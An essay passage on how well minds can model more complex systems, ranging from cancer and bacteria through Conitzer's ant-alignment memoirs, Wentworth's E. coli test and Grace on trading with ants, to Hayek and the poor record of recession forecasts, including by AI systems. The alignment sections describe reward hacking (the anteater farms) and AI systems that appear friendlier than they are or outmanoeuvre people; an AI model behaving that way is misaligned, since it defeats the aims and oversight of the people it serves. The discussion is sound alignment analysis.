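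Each transition brings problems that the former individuals never had. A bacterium that divides whenever it has enough food leaves more descendants, but a cell in a human body that does the same may start a cancer. In *Cancer across the tree of life*, Aktipis, Boddy and colleagues (2015) describe cancer as cheating, meaning that a cell gains by breaking rules the other cells keep, though without any intention. Cells in a body have to restrain their division, die when the body needs them to, specialise, share resources and look after the material around them. Cancer cells can break all of these rules.

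Larger bodies should suffer more from this problem, since they have more cells that can go wrong. Within our own species they do. Taller people get more cancer than shorter ones, as Lynch (2025) notes in *Peto's paradox revisited (revisited, revisited, revisited, and revisited yet again)*. But a whale weighs about a thousand times as much as a person, and its cancer risk is nowhere near a thousand times as high. This mismatch is known as Peto's paradox. Butler, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for Peto's paradox in terrestrial vertebrates*, rejected the paradox after finding that larger species do get more cancer. Simons (2025), in *Peto's paradox's relevance is off the scale*, replies that the increase is small compared with what body mass predicts, and that the paradox was always about this gap.

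Simons is more convincing about the word "paradox", but Butler and colleagues also help explain the gap. They found that changes in body size in birds and mammals drove the evolution of tighter control over cell growth. *Trans-Scale Insights into Variability in Radiation Cancer Risk* reports that elephants, for instance, have 20 copies of a gene that suppresses tumours. Anyone who estimated a whale's cancer risk from human figures would be assuming that whales have only human defences.

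### What bacteria can do that people cannot

Larger organisms are not better at everything. *Thiomargarita* and its relatives get their energy from hydrogen sulfide, which is poisonous to people, and live where the sulfide meets oxygen or nitrate. When *Imaging of Cellular Oxidoreductase Activity Suggests Mixotrophic Metabolisms in Thiomargarita spp* appeared in 2017, biologists could not keep *Thiomargarita* alive for long outside its natural sediment.

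Biologists know *E. coli* far better, but it still surprises them. El-Hajj and Newman grew a mutant that reached 750 micrometres, several hundred times the normal length, and in a rich medium it showed no sign of metabolic trouble. This is surprising because the cell's interior is so crowded with large molecules that many researchers expect the crowding to slow everything down. El-Hajj and Newman suggest that the cell can solve its problems "better than we can understand them". Selection produced the cell's chemistry, so its solutions work even though the cell doesn't understand them, and even if no one can explain them.

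### Kelly's argument that there is no ladder

In *The AI Cargo Cult*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) uses differences like these to attack the idea of superhuman AI. Humans, cockroaches and bacteria all come from unbroken lines of successful reproduction going back about three billion years, so in his view none of them is more evolved than the others. He argues that intelligence can't be ranked on a single scale either. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, an octopus and a gorilla, because each is good at different things, and a squirrel can remember where it left several thousand acorns. He concludes that "smarter than humans" is a meaningless concept. He also thinks trade-offs will prevent any single mind from being best at everything, and he asks what evidence there is that humans are not already at or near the limit of intelligence.

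Kelly is right that intelligence has many dimensions, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel make a similar point, but his conclusion does not follow. Two systems with no overall ranking can still be very unequal in the abilities that decide a particular contest. A bacterium can have better chemistry than a person and still be helpless when that person takes an antibiotic. *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a blog post replying to Kelly and the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, makes this objection about AI, pointing out that some sets of skills let an agent change the world more effectively than others, whether or not one calls them intelligence.

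The post also questions the trade-offs. A human brain has to fit through a birth canal, run on little energy and get rid of its heat, and its long nerve fibres carry signals slowly. Computers have different limits. Human abilities also don't generally seem to trade off against one another, since people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others. Supposing that AI must stop near the human level because brains do would repeat the bacterium's mistake.

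Still, the lack of a known barrier does not show how far any particular system will get, and the post does not measure this. Experience since 2017 counts against the stronger form of Kelly's claim, that a mind that does many things will do none of them very well. Single AI models now write software, translate text and prove theorems.

### Copies, mergers and different speeds

Some of what people believe about minds may likewise depend on human circumstances. A person has one body and takes about two decades to educate, and any knowledge they have not passed on is lost when they die. Developers can copy an AI system, run it at different speeds and, to some extent, merge what separate copies have learned. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel focused on such advantages in a 2025 essay about fully automated firms. He thought people overlooked them because they were concentrating on how intelligent each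 system would be.

A company cannot copy its best engineer, so it competes for rare skills and spends years training beginners. Once a developer has trained an AI system, each further copy needs only the computing power to run it. So far, no organisation has been able to double its number of experts in a day, but only because of how people learn, so it would be a mistake to treat this limit as universal.

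Copying an AI model also creates problems, because the copies are likely to share the same mistakes. A patient gains by asking five doctors because they trained in different places and tend to make different mistakes. Agreement among five copies of one model means much less. A weakness in the model also affects every copy at once, while a similar weakness in a person would affect only one employee.

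Political institutions depend on similar facts. Haldane recalls that Greek philosophers thought a small city was the largest possible democracy, because all the citizens had to listen to the speakers and vote directly. Representative government later removed that limit. But elections still rely on nobody being able to create large numbers of new voters quickly. If AI systems had votes, whoever could afford enough computers could create a majority.

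Copies of an AI may not cooperate as the cells of a body do. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* distinguishes transitions that unite relatives, such as the cells of one body, from those that unite unrelated partners. Copies of an AI are more alike than any relatives, but that doesn't give them a common aim. If one copy negotiates for a buyer and another for a seller, each may try to get the better of the other. The copies also don't form a new individual by Maynard Smith and Szathmáry's standard, as long as developers can still copy each of them separately.

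The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* describes an argument by the biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg that humans and AI could one day function as a single evolutionary individual. According to the institute's *When does a tool become part of an individual?*, Rainey has since argued that this would require combinations of humans and AI to vary, reproduce and pass on their organisation, so that selection could act on the combination as a whole. Even heavy daily use of AI would not meet these conditions.

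Merging is harder to judge than copying. People pool what they know through speech and writing, which are slow and leave much out. Developers can train one model on the records of many copies, or average the parameters of closely related models, but the result may lose some of the skills that went into it. A central system directing ten thousand copies would also be able to take in only so much of what they reported, a difficulty it would share with Ashby's general, whose signallers could not report everything the enemy did.

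Speed also has limits, because thinking faster doesn't make an experiment finish sooner. The blog post uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a speed superintelligence, a mind that may reason no better than the cleverest humans but does so several orders of magnitude faster. To a mind running a thousand times faster than a person, a one-day experiment would seem to last nearly three years. Such a mind would have good reason to plan each experiment far more thoroughly than a human scientist does, and to run many at once if it had the equipment.

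Kelly argues that people who expect intelligence alone to bring rapid progress forget how much of science consists of waiting for results, a mistake he calls "thinkism". He is right that a simulation can run faster than the system it models only by leaving something out, and that researchers must still test it against the real thing. If cells take ten weeks to show the effect of a drug, a faster mind or a thousand copies of it would still have to wait ten weeks to see it. But he goes too far when he says that physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new without a collider, since mathematicians don't need one and physicists might find something new in data they already have.

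## Ants giving instructions to humans

A gut bacterium has no say in whether a person takes an antibiotic. People hope to have a say in what advanced AI does by aligning it, which means getting it to act as they want. Conitzer asks what success would look like if the AI were as far above people as people are above ants. He supposes that ants have aligned humans, and he writes seven short memoirs in the voices of humans who serve them.

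He sets aside how ants could do this and whether humans ought to be anyone's servants. He also rules out the easy success of humans looking after ants according to human ideas of what is good for an ant. The humans have to do what the ants would want in terms of the ants' own concepts, because researchers usually hope for something similar from AI. These researchers expect people to specify what matters and keep a good deal of control over what happens.

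### Spears and anteater farms

In the first memoir, humans build bridges for their colony and kill anteaters with spears. They do both better than ants could, and they find the work satisfying. Then ants begin to die in large numbers for no obvious reason. The humans have done everything the ants knew how to ask for, but none of it required studying disease, so they never did. They carry on with their tasks while colonies collapse. These humans resemble an AI that does the jobs people already understand and never learns anything further.

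The humans in the second memoir may act as they like, and they get the most satisfaction from killing an anteater close to a colony. They therefore farm anteaters on a large part of the land and drop each one right beside a colony before spearing it. Occasionally an anteater eats many ants before the humans kill it, which saddens them, but on average the arrangement gives them as much satisfaction as possible. If the ants understood the arrangement, they would prefer to have no humans at all.

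AI researchers call this kind of failure reward hacking, in which a system scores well on the measure its designers chose without doing what they wanted. The usual illustration is an AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips because its makers asked for paperclips. Conitzer thinks such examples mislead in one respect, because the reader sees at once what was wrong with the request and thinks the makers should have too. His ants have no concept of an anteater farm, so they could not have foreseen one, and nobody could explain the farms to them even after the farms existed. People might likewise never find out what an AI had done to them, or why.

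This is the clearest case so far of a modeller that lacks the concept it needs. The ants have no concept of a farm, but they can still notice that they are worse off, because anteaters keep turning up beside their colonies. If they still had the power to withdraw their instructions, they could do so without knowing what had gone wrong. In the memoir, they have no such power. How much the missing concept harms them therefore depends partly on whether they can withdraw their instructions.

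### The fungus

The next three memoirs restrict the humans in ways that might prevent anteater farms, and in each of them a fungus kills the ants.

In the third case, the humans are free to study the world in their spare time, but they perform only the old tasks for the ants. They know a little about infectious disease and soon identify the fungus, but they do nothing about it. They end up with more time to study because fewer colonies need bridges. Conitzer suggests that an AI might come to behave like this if its developers trained it to copy demonstrations of approved actions, or if they forbade it to act on theories that people cannot understand.

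The humans in the fourth memoir are only allowed to give the ants information. They learn to tell the ants where food and predators are, although an ant that knows where a predator is cannot always avoid it. The humans cannot explain infection at all. This restriction corresponds to proposals for an AI that only answers questions, such as Scientist AI, a 2025 design by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues.

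In the fifth, the humans may act on their own theories as long as an ant could recognise each action. They turn infected ants away from the colony and stop others from following. They can't use an antifungal drug, because an ant couldn't recognise that action, so the fungus spreads anyway. Conitzer doubts that this restriction would even prevent the earlier trouble, since humans who may redirect ants could steer them towards anteaters, then kill the anteaters at the last moment for the reward.

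The ants understand neither the farms nor the drug, so a rule that limits the humans to methods the ants understand excludes both, even though their results differ. Many patients could not say how an antibiotic works, but they can tell whether they have recovered. Similarly, ants that could give instructions might be able to reward humans for a thriving colony. That would get the fungus treated, but it would also allow a new kind of reward hacking, since a human whose only aim was to maximise the number of living ants might breed them in stacked trays. Rewarding results would also fail whenever the harm came too late for the ants to object, or took a form they could not perceive. Judging by results is still better than any of these three arrangements, and people already rely on it with doctors and engineers.

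### Laboratories on Mars

The sixth memoir comes closest to this. The humans may do whatever they think will protect the ants, but they may not alter what the ants care about most, such as the ant hill, a "sacred concept". They have covered Mars with laboratories and are spreading through the galaxy, all for the ants' safety. They work to prevent new diseases, meteorite strikes and volcanic eruptions, and they hope one day to move the Earth out of danger as the sun changes. The ants know nothing of this and carry on as before.

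Conitzer accepts that some people would settle for such an arrangement. He warns that readers may recoil from a universe full of human servants only because they sympathise with humans, who stand for AI in the story. His own doubts are about the rule, which forbids anyone to move the ants or change their hills, though the ants might have liked to live on other planets, even in slightly different hills. It may also be impossible to separate what is sacred from everything else, or the sacred concept may not match anything real. He cites Wentworth's example of people who care about what happens to ghosts. An AI that knows there are no ghosts cannot satisfy that wish as it stands.

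By the seventh memoir, the humans are trying to work out what the ants would want if they understood everything humans understand. The narrator, a spaceship engineer, helps accelerate some ants to nearly the speed of light, so that time passes more slowly for them and they can watch other colonies develop at high speed. A Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences has decided, after some controversy, that ants would probably want this. The Council gave up asking the ants long ago and now interprets their behaviour and the little they can communicate. The memoir mirrors an approach the computer scientist Stuart Russell has proposed, in which an AI starts out uncertain of what people want and learns it from what they do.

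Conitzer is not sure the Council's question has an answer, because an ant that could understand these possibilities would no longer be an ant as we know it. The Council might simply maximise the ants' pleasure minus their pain. But then it would be acting on its own view of what is good for ants, and Conitzer ruled out that kind of success at the start.

This doubt is strong about near-light-speed travel and much weaker about the fungus. Ants already do a great deal to keep their colonies alive, so the Council needs little imagination to conclude that they would accept an antifungal. Its method becomes arbitrary only as the options move away from anything ants respond to. Conitzer is probably right that none of the seven arrangements is completely satisfactory, but the sixth and seventh leave the ants far better off than the first five.

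### Five ways AI might not be to us as we are to ants

Conitzer suspects that capable researchers work on these approaches, many of which seem to fall short, because they often have a more modest AI in mind, even when they describe it as superhuman. He considers five versions of this more modest AI.

One possibility is an AI that is slightly better than people at everything. It might understand every subject about as well as a very talented person could understand one after a lifetime of study. People could then follow its reasoning with enough effort and help, which ants can never do with humans. Conitzer finds it implausible that humans are already close to the limit for minds of their kind, since they appeared so recently. He takes more seriously the idea that language and culture let human understanding grow indefinitely. But that would keep people out of the ants' position only if nothing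 important is permanently beyond their understanding, and he sees no reason to be confident of that.

He thinks it more realistic to expect an AI that is vastly superior in only some respects. Such a system might suddenly release an organism that kills everyone, by accident or on someone's malicious instructions, yet be unable to develop a truly new scientific theory or keep itself running for more than a year. It could exist well before any superintelligence. Chilson and Schwitzgebel likewise expect AI to have uneven abilities. Ordinary alignment methods would then be more useful than the memoirs suggest, because people would still understand much of what the system was doing.

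A third kind of AI only imitates people, but does so extremely well and with advantages in speed and scale. Its understanding might be shallow, and an occasional odd mistake might reveal this, but it could still be dangerous. It might outmanoeuvre people or slowly damage something that society depends on. Conitzer doesn't judge this case separately and thinks there may be no sharp line between it and the previous one. It is hard to call a model's understanding of mathematics shallow when it can prove theorems.

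An AI that isn't superintelligent might also be able to build one that is. People could try to stop it, or could ask it to help align whatever it built. Conitzer expects some benefit from that help, but points out that the AI would probably know as little as people do about how things look to a superintelligence.

The last possibility is an AI that surpasses people intellectually in every way but has no access to what it is like to be human. Conitzer compares it to the philosopher Frank Jackson's colour scientist, who has spent her whole life in black-and-white surroundings. However much she knows about colour, she does not know what it is like to see red. People might have something to tell the AI that it could not work out for itself. He admits that the comparison with ants is strained here, because humans find it hard to imagine being an ant but have experiences of their own, while an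 AI might have none.

Several of these could be true together. Conitzer does not claim that AI must end up in the position of the humans in his memoirs, but he argues that the methods researchers can test today are the least likely to carry over to an AI that far above us. He also argues that researchers should say which kind of AI they mean.

He also suggests that aligning a true superintelligence may be "philosophy-complete", meaning that doing it really well would require solving every problem in philosophy. For instance, if there are facts about right and wrong, a superintelligence may be better placed than people to discover them. But people may not like what it finds. He imagines it discovering that the right thing to do is to let humanity die out and to fill the universe with lizards. He does not treat the difficulty as a reason to give up, since computer scientists often find methods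 that work reasonably well in practice for problems they do not expect to solve both exactly and quickly.

### A few cells under a microscope

Conitzer asks what the ants should want from humans. *The E-Coli Test for AI Alignment*, which John Wentworth posted on the forum LessWrong in 2018, considers a similar problem from the stronger side, with the reader as the AI and a few bacteria in place of people. Wentworth anticipates two excuses. The reader may say that the cells have no consistent values and just follow simple routines, and he answers that humans have no consistent values either. The reader may also say that cells cannot learn or reflect, and he replies that humans will probably have the same trouble once a problem demands enough computation.

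Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, disputed this second answer in the comments on the post. He argued that a person shown several slightly wiser versions of themselves can try to choose the one that best captures what they really value. That version can then choose among still wiser ones, and the process may go on for a long time. Christiano conceded that it might stall if people could no longer tell which changes would compromise their values, or that it might lead somewhere crazy. But nobody can start the process with *E. coli*, so the attempt gives little evidence of how far it would go with people.

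Wentworth agreed that a cell is useless for studying this process directly. But he replied that anyone who lacks the tools to think about a single cell's values presumably also lacks the tools to tell whether the process leads to anything like human values. Another commenter, Gordon Seidoh Worley, doubted that people have such preferences. He suspected that "decisions" and "preferences" are largely descriptions people give afterwards of whatever their brains did.

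Christiano's argument is stronger here. Wentworth assumes that attempts to read the cell's values fail because the tools are poor, but the cell may have no values to find. The commenter mako yass made a related point: a correct procedure for finding out what a system desires should give no defined result for a bacterium. Worley's doubt is a good reason not to treat people's rankings as exact, but people can still give rankings, unlike bacteria. However, Christiano has shown only that the test is poor evidence against his method. Each version would rely on the judgement of the one before, so small errors could still add up.

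Rohin Shah, who also works on AI alignment, listed three more differences: people will know that someone has created an AI, they will have designed it, and they can answer its questions. A commenter called Shmi doubted the first, arguing that if somebody built an AI in secret, other people might interpret its actions in familiar terms, much as a bacterium might register something only as food or danger. Shah explained that he meant the people who create and deploy the system, so his point holds only for developers and those they choose to tell. Benquo, another commenter, thought that people are already in roughly this position with the economy.

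Wentworth accepted the first two differences but rejected the third. A person might answer a question by typing yes or no, and a bacterium by swimming up one of two channels on a chip. He argued that in both cases it is the AI's job to bridge the communication gap. Shah replied that designers can build a means of communication into an AI, whereas with *E. coli* someone would have to discover how the cells communicate. Shmi added that people's explanations of their own behaviour are often rationalisations, and Shah answered that they still contain useful information.

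The critics of the test are right here too. A bacterium that swims up a channel is responding to the chemicals in front of it, and no one can ask it about a channel that has not been built. People can describe things that are absent or imaginary, and can object when someone misunderstands them. They also have some understanding of their own minds, as Charlie Steiner noted in his comment. To learn whether people would object to the human equivalent of an anteater farm, an AI could describe the plan and ask them. This would not help with a plan that human concepts cannot describe, but people are still much better off than ants, which cannot be told about any farm.

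### Why people do not trade with ants

Language also matters in a dispute over whether a powerful AI would trade with humans rather than kill them. Some people hope it would, and others reply that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), who studies the future of AI, thinks this reply gets the reason wrong, because it suggests that ants have nothing people want or couldn't simply take. Ants could clean the insides of pipes, mend cracks, look for smoke inside walls and keep other insects off crops. People could kill the ants and take their crumbs, but they couldn't get most of this work by force.

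Ants would also be cheap. Grace estimates that a million of them eat about two kilograms of food a day, which costs around $3 if they accept sugar, and she allows $5 to draw them away from foraging. She estimates that a colony can move roughly 70 grams a day, based on how long meat ants take to strip a small animal's carcass. She guesses that this is more than the crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria, which would otherwise need a cleaner at about $35 an hour. The 70 grams is generous because it counts the animal's bones as meat, but ants half as productive would still be good value.

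Grace concludes that people fail to trade with ants because they cannot tell ants what they want or what they would give in return. Ants may also lack the memory and stable identity needed to keep a promise. Even a very simple exchange would benefit both sides. If people could get ants to leave the house in return for a plate of honey in the garden, they would not have to go to the trouble of killing them. AI can already communicate with people, so trade between them does not face the main obstacle to trade with ants. Grace anticipates the objection that a superintelligence might find human concepts as inadequate as people find those of ants, and replies that useful bargains need only a few simple concepts.

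She is right about ants, and right that a shared language makes people more useful to an AI than ants are to people. But this protects people less than it may seem to, because a stronger party that can communicate with a weaker one can give it orders as well as offer it payment. One of her own examples of a simple message, that people won't kill the ants if they go elsewhere, is closer to a threat than a trade.

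Trade also lasts only while the weaker side's work is worth its cost. People communicated with working horses well enough to use them for thousands of years, and fed them in return. When tractors and lorries could do the same work for less, the number of horses fell steeply, although people could communicate with them as well as ever. Grace acknowledges that AI will probably be able to do everything people do at some point, but adds that this need not happen as soon as AI becomes very powerful, and that people might remain useful for some niche tasks for a while. How long that would last depends on costs, which the comparison with ants doesn't cover.

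### What a comparison between species can establish

In an essay that opens with a section called "When species meet", the philosopher Joe Carlsmith reduces the case for worrying about AI to a single premise and the conclusion that it is scary. The premise is that AGIs (AI systems with general abilities like those of people) would be like a second advanced species on Earth, more powerful than humans. He sometimes adds that chimpanzees should be careful about inventing humans. He likes the argument as a way of prompting an intuition, but calls it "very far from airtight".

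The argument establishes that a weaker species can depend on how a stronger one behaves, whatever the weaker one wants, but it doesn't establish what the stronger one will do. Carlsmith gives the example of Craig Foster, a filmmaker who visited an octopus almost every day for much of her short life, until she would sit on his chest while he stroked her. Foster was gentle even though he was the more powerful of the two. Predicting from that friendship alone that AI will be kind, or from the anteaters that it will be unkind, would be choosing an example to suit the answer.

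Carlsmith draws a different warning from bears. Timothy Treadwell spent thirteen summers among grizzly bears in Alaska, talking to them and sometimes petting them, until a bear killed and ate him and his girlfriend in 2003. The director Werner Herzog, who made a documentary about him, saw no kinship or understanding in the bears' faces. Carlsmith expects AI to be different, because it will speak to people and understand them very well, perhaps better than they understand themselves. But an AI could understand people without caring about them. Developers train AI systems to seem human, and the systems may also have reasons to appear friendlier than they are. This could make them harder to judge than the bears, which Treadwell misjudged after filming them for hundreds of hours, even though they weren't trying to please him.

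So language helps the AI learn about people more reliably than it helps people learn about the AI. But Carlsmith notes that if AIs are like aliens, they are aliens that people get to build, and Shah made the same point about the bacteria. Ants never chose what kind of humans there would be, whereas developers can compare many versions of a system, study it from the inside and decide not to release it.

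However, people can make something without understanding it. Developers train an AI model towards the behaviour they want and do not write its internal workings by hand, so they are in some ways like breeders. In the early nineteenth century, many Irish farmers grew a potato called the Lumper because it gave large crops on poor soil. They did not know how little resistance it had to a blight that reached Ireland in 1845.

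## People and the economy they make up

The Irish farmers who grew the Lumper potato belonged to an economy that nobody had designed. It consisted of farmers, landlords and merchants, none of whom could see more than a small part of it. People today are in a similar position in a world economy of about eight billion people. Anyone who tries to predict that economy is also part of it, and many of the other people in it are just as clever. Economists have published such predictions for decades, so we can check how accurate they have been.

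### Hayek's limit on what a mind can explain

The economist Friedrich Hayek, in *The Sensory Order* (1952), argued that no mind can fully explain another mind as complex as itself. The book is about psychology, and it treats explanation as a kind of sorting. A person explains an event by putting its parts into classes and knowing what happens when members of those classes come together. The argument runs roughly as follows:

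1. The complexity of an object is the number of headings under which a sorting apparatus classifies it.
2. If there are *n* headings, and an object may or may not fall under each, there are 2ⁿ possible kinds of object.
3. An apparatus that tells all the kinds apart needs 2ⁿ different responses, and this number measures its own complexity.
4. Since 2ⁿ is always larger than *n*, the apparatus must be more complex than anything it sorts.
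5. A brain is an apparatus of this sort, so it cannot fully explain a brain as complex as itself.

With ten headings, the apparatus needs 1,024 responses. Hayek also describes a machine that sorts objects by length. Each object has only one length, but the machine needs a different response for every length it might have to sort. If the argument holds for a single brain, it holds even more strongly for an economy, which contains many brains.

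Hayek's *n* and 2ⁿ measure different things, because he counts the features of the object but the possible states of the apparatus. Ten two-way switches have 1,024 possible settings, enough for every kind of object with ten features. But if we count the switches the same way as the objects, they have only ten features. An apparatus can therefore be exactly as complex as the objects it sorts.

Counting does support the weaker claim that a brain, like any modeller, needs a coarse model of a target with more states than its own memory has. A brain also cannot both hold and use a complete record of its own state, because the record would take up all its memory. But an explanation is usually much shorter than a complete record. For example, a program can print its own full text, because the text contains only the rules and not every state the computer passes through while running it.

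Hayek's argument also applies only to a brain working alone. He describes a calculating machine that can show no number above 999,999,999. It can reach that total by adding 500 million different pairs of numbers, and the total just below it in almost as many ways. He infers that nobody could use the machine to work out how many calculations it can do, because the answer would be too big to show. Someone with a pencil can get round this limit by working out the answer in parts and writing down each part as the machine shows it. If one counts only additions of two different numbers, the answer is 500,000,000 squared, or 250 quadrillion.

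The pencil is an example of scaffolding, which lets someone think beyond what a bare brain can do. Scaffolding also includes language, mathematics, instruments, computers and other people. Hayek partly accepted this, granting that people who understood the brain's general principle might build a machine that predicted what a brain would do. Lewis (2017) reads Hayek's main argument against explaining the mind in purely physical terms as an argument about computation, and better computers raise the limits on computation. The remaining part of Hayek's claim is that a person could not hold all the details in mind at once, even if a machine had worked them out correctly.

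### Patterns, events and prices

An incomplete explanation can still be useful. Hayek remarks that people may know exactly how waves form on water and still be unable to predict the shape of a wave at a particular spot in the ocean. In *The Theory of Complex Phenomena* (1964), he drew the same distinction for societies and used the term "pattern prediction" for predicting the general kind of thing a complex system will do, but not the particular events.

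If a city caps rents far below what tenants are willing to pay, an economist can predict a shortage, in which more people look for flats than can find them. This is a pattern prediction. To predict a particular event, such as which flat a certain family will be living in two years later, the economist would have to know about every landlord and every competing tenant. *Lesser Degrees of Explanation*, a paper on Hayek's method, adds that the theory may leave so much open that nobody could derive the event from it even with all the data. Hayek nevertheless insisted that evidence can refute a pattern prediction, as it would here if flats stood empty all over the city at the capped rent.

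Hayek had explained earlier, in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), how people get by in an economy that none of them knows in detail. In his example, if a tin mine closes or someone finds a profitable new use for tin, the price goes up and people all over the world use less tin. Hardly any of them need to know why it has become scarce. The price reflects what the mine's owners know about supply and what each manufacturer knows about switching to something else, though no one person knows all of this. But prices don't make the economy predictable. Econlib (2016) notes that there are too many of them, and they depend on one another too much, for anyone to forecast them accurately in detail.

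A manufacturer responding to the price of tin resembles *E. coli* responding to warmth, since both can do the right thing without knowing the cause. Both can also be misled. If speculators drive up the price while tin is plentiful, manufacturers will save tin unnecessarily. Unlike the bacterium, they can investigate why the price has risen, and some traders make a living by doing so.

### Five recessions out of 153

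Economists find it much harder to predict when a whole economy will shrink. *How Well Do Economists Forecast Recessions?* (An, Jalles and Loungani, 2018), a working paper of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), compares the average forecast of a group of private economists for each of 63 countries with the results between 1992 and 2014. It counts a recession whenever a country's output fell over a calendar year, which happened in 153 of 1,306 cases.

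| When the economists made the forecast | Recessions foreseen, out of 153 | False alarms, in 1,153 other years |
|---|---|---|
| April of the year before | 5 | 8 |
| October of the year before | 14 | 18 |
| April of the year itself | 84 | 27 |
| October of the year itself | 118 | 33 |

In April of the year before, the economists forecast 5 of the 153 recessions, or about 3%. They forecast a recession 13 times in all, and 8 of those forecasts were wrong. Overall they were right in 1,150 cases, while predicting growth every time would have been right in 1,153. The IMF did about as well, forecasting 6 of the 153 recessions.

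Recessions are unusual, so growth is nearly always the best single guess, and an economist who predicts growth may still see a real risk of recession. But in the April before a recession year, the average forecast was for growth of about 3%, close to the forecast for any other year. Economists evidently could not yet tell which years had a higher risk of recession. They began to lower their forecasts around the middle of that year, though by far too little. Many of the 153 recessions were part of the worldwide slump of 2009, so they are not 153 separate tests. The economists' earlier record is even worse, since they missed all 70 recessions before that slump.

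An and colleagues list several possible reasons. Data may arrive late, models may be unable to produce extreme results, and the events that set off a recession may be hard to foresee. A false alarm may also hurt an economist's reputation more than a correct warning helps it. But economists missed strong booms as well, and even in December of a boom year their forecasts were about 1.5 percentage points too low. This suggests that they lacked information or were slow to accept any news, not just bad news.

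A longer count of downturns by the economist Andrew Brigden, which starts in 1988 and includes very small economies such as Nauru, is no more encouraging (BNN Bloomberg, 2019). The IMF had projected fewer than a quarter of these downturns by the spring of the year in which each occurred.

More recently, economists have made the opposite mistake, predicting recessions that did not come. In 2022, most of them expected a recession in the United States, but it had not come by the following July (Fortune, 2023). In *The odd disappearance of the business cycle*, Sumner (2026) adds that pundits wrongly predicted a recession after the tariffs of April 2025, and he tells forecasters to stop trying. Because he selects failed forecasts, the full count by An and colleagues is better evidence, but it supports much the same conclusion.

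Even the recent past can be hard to estimate. *What Will the GDP Report Say Tomorrow?*, a post on the blog Economist Writing Every Day, tracks four forecasts, including ones from a statistical model, a betting market and a survey of experts. All four put annualised US growth in the last quarter of 2025 at well over 2%. The official figure was 1.4% at first, and statisticians later revised it to 0.5%. The quarter was weak largely because of cuts in government spending, which the models had missed.

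The latest forecasts differ in tone, though they may not contradict each other. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports that macroeconomists see little risk of a US recession soon. Their most common answer for when the next one will start was 2029 or later, and they thought the likely cause would be a collapse in AI spending. Pringle (2026), in *The seeds of the next recession are being sown*, reports that the forecasting firm Oxford Economics expects a "deep and painful" recession. Forecasters' past record gives little reason to rely on their predictions of when a recession will start.

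### What economists do get right

Economists do better in ordinary years. In January 2025, economists surveyed by the *Wall Street Journal* expected US inflation of close to 3%, and actual inflation was 2.7%. *How Good Were 2025 Forecasts?*, from Economist Writing Every Day, scores this as a direct hit. It is weak evidence of skill, because inflation had been 2.9% the year before and anyone who expected little change would have done about as well.

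Their more impressive successes are pattern predictions about what cannot last. If money can move freely across a country's borders, the government cannot both fix its exchange rate and choose interest rates to suit its own economy. Britain tied the pound to other European currencies in 1990. German interest rates then rose, while Britain was in recession and needed lower ones. The theory implied that Britain would have to accept high interest rates or give up the fixed rate, but not when. On 16 September 1992, the government raised its interest rate from 10% to 12%, announced a further rise to 15%, and abandoned the fixed exchange rate that evening.

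Economists can also predict with some confidence that a government will cause high inflation if it pays its bills by creating money very rapidly, though they cannot predict the price of bread in that country on a given day.

### Forecasts by AI systems

Irwin (2026) writes in *AI economic research is getting really good* that AI tools can now do much of an economist's work. In *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four AI systems on 16 US indicators, including inflation, output and employment. In the weeks before each official release, the systems searched the web and estimated the figure every hour. The researchers gave more weight to indicators that usually move the stock market, and scored the systems on a scale where zero matched the median of the economists Bloomberg surveys.

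The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5, scored 0.004, effectively tying with the economists. The AI systems tended to beat the economists on production and housing but not on prices and spending. Consumer prices, retail sales and a second measure of inflation accounted for 87% of the average system's shortfall. In a later test, a team of agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.020, while the same model alone scored −0.080. The team's forecasts stayed closer to the economists' forecasts, and it correctly predicted the direction of the surprise 54% of the time, compared with 38% for the single model.

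All these systems date from 2025, and stronger ones now exist. They also estimated figures for a month or quarter that was over or nearly over, which is much easier than predicting a recession a year ahead. The same caution may apply to a machine-learning model at the Czech central bank. EconoTimes' *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (2026) gives the model's average error for quarterly output as 0.22 percentage points, compared with 0.21 for the bank's economists.

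Evidence about longer forecasts is mixed. The Czech bank also tested chatbots on year-ahead inflation for 2019 to 2024 and concluded that they could not yet replace its usual methods, according to Central Banking's *CNB study highlights AI's limits as inflation forecasting tool*. *Can LLM Improve for Expert Forecast Combination?* (2025) found that an AI could combine European experts' forecasts better than a simple average, especially a year ahead. Both tests used past years, so the AIs may have seen the results in their training data. Zhao and colleagues avoided this problem by using only figures that had not yet been published.

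Using many AI forecasters may not help much either. In *Prompting for Policy* (Iadisernia and Camassa, 2025), an AI played a variety of experts in 50 rounds of a European survey, and its forecasts varied far less than those of the real experts. Agreement among AI forecasters of this kind is therefore weak evidence, as is agreement among copies of one model. A good record also guarantees little about later forecasts. *LGB+* (2026) compared traditional models, machine learning and professional forecasters on US data, and found that most models that did well before COVID struggled afterwards, and vice versa.

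### When people react to the model

COVID changed the economy from outside, but a government can also break an economic pattern by basing policy on it, as the economist Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation: A Critique* (1976). His argument, now known as the Lucas critique, is easiest to see with invented numbers.

Suppose workers and firms agree wages a year in advance, based on the inflation they expect. If prices then rise faster than they expected, labour is cheap compared with what firms earn from their products, so firms hire more people. In percentages, let

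unemployment = 6 − ½ × (inflation − expected inflation)

For decades, inflation has averaged 2%, and everyone expects 2%. Unemployment was 6% in years when inflation was 2%, 5% when inflation happened to reach 4%, and 4% when it happened to reach 6%. An economist who studies these records finds that each extra point of inflation reduces unemployment by half a point, and the rule fits every year perfectly.

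The government wants to cut unemployment from 6% to 4%, so it raises inflation from 2% to 6% and keeps it there. The plan works for a year. Then workers and firms come to expect 6% inflation and write it into their wage agreements, and unemployment goes back to 6% even though inflation is still high. To get unemployment down to 4% again, the government would need to raise inflation to 10%, and that would work only until people expected it too.

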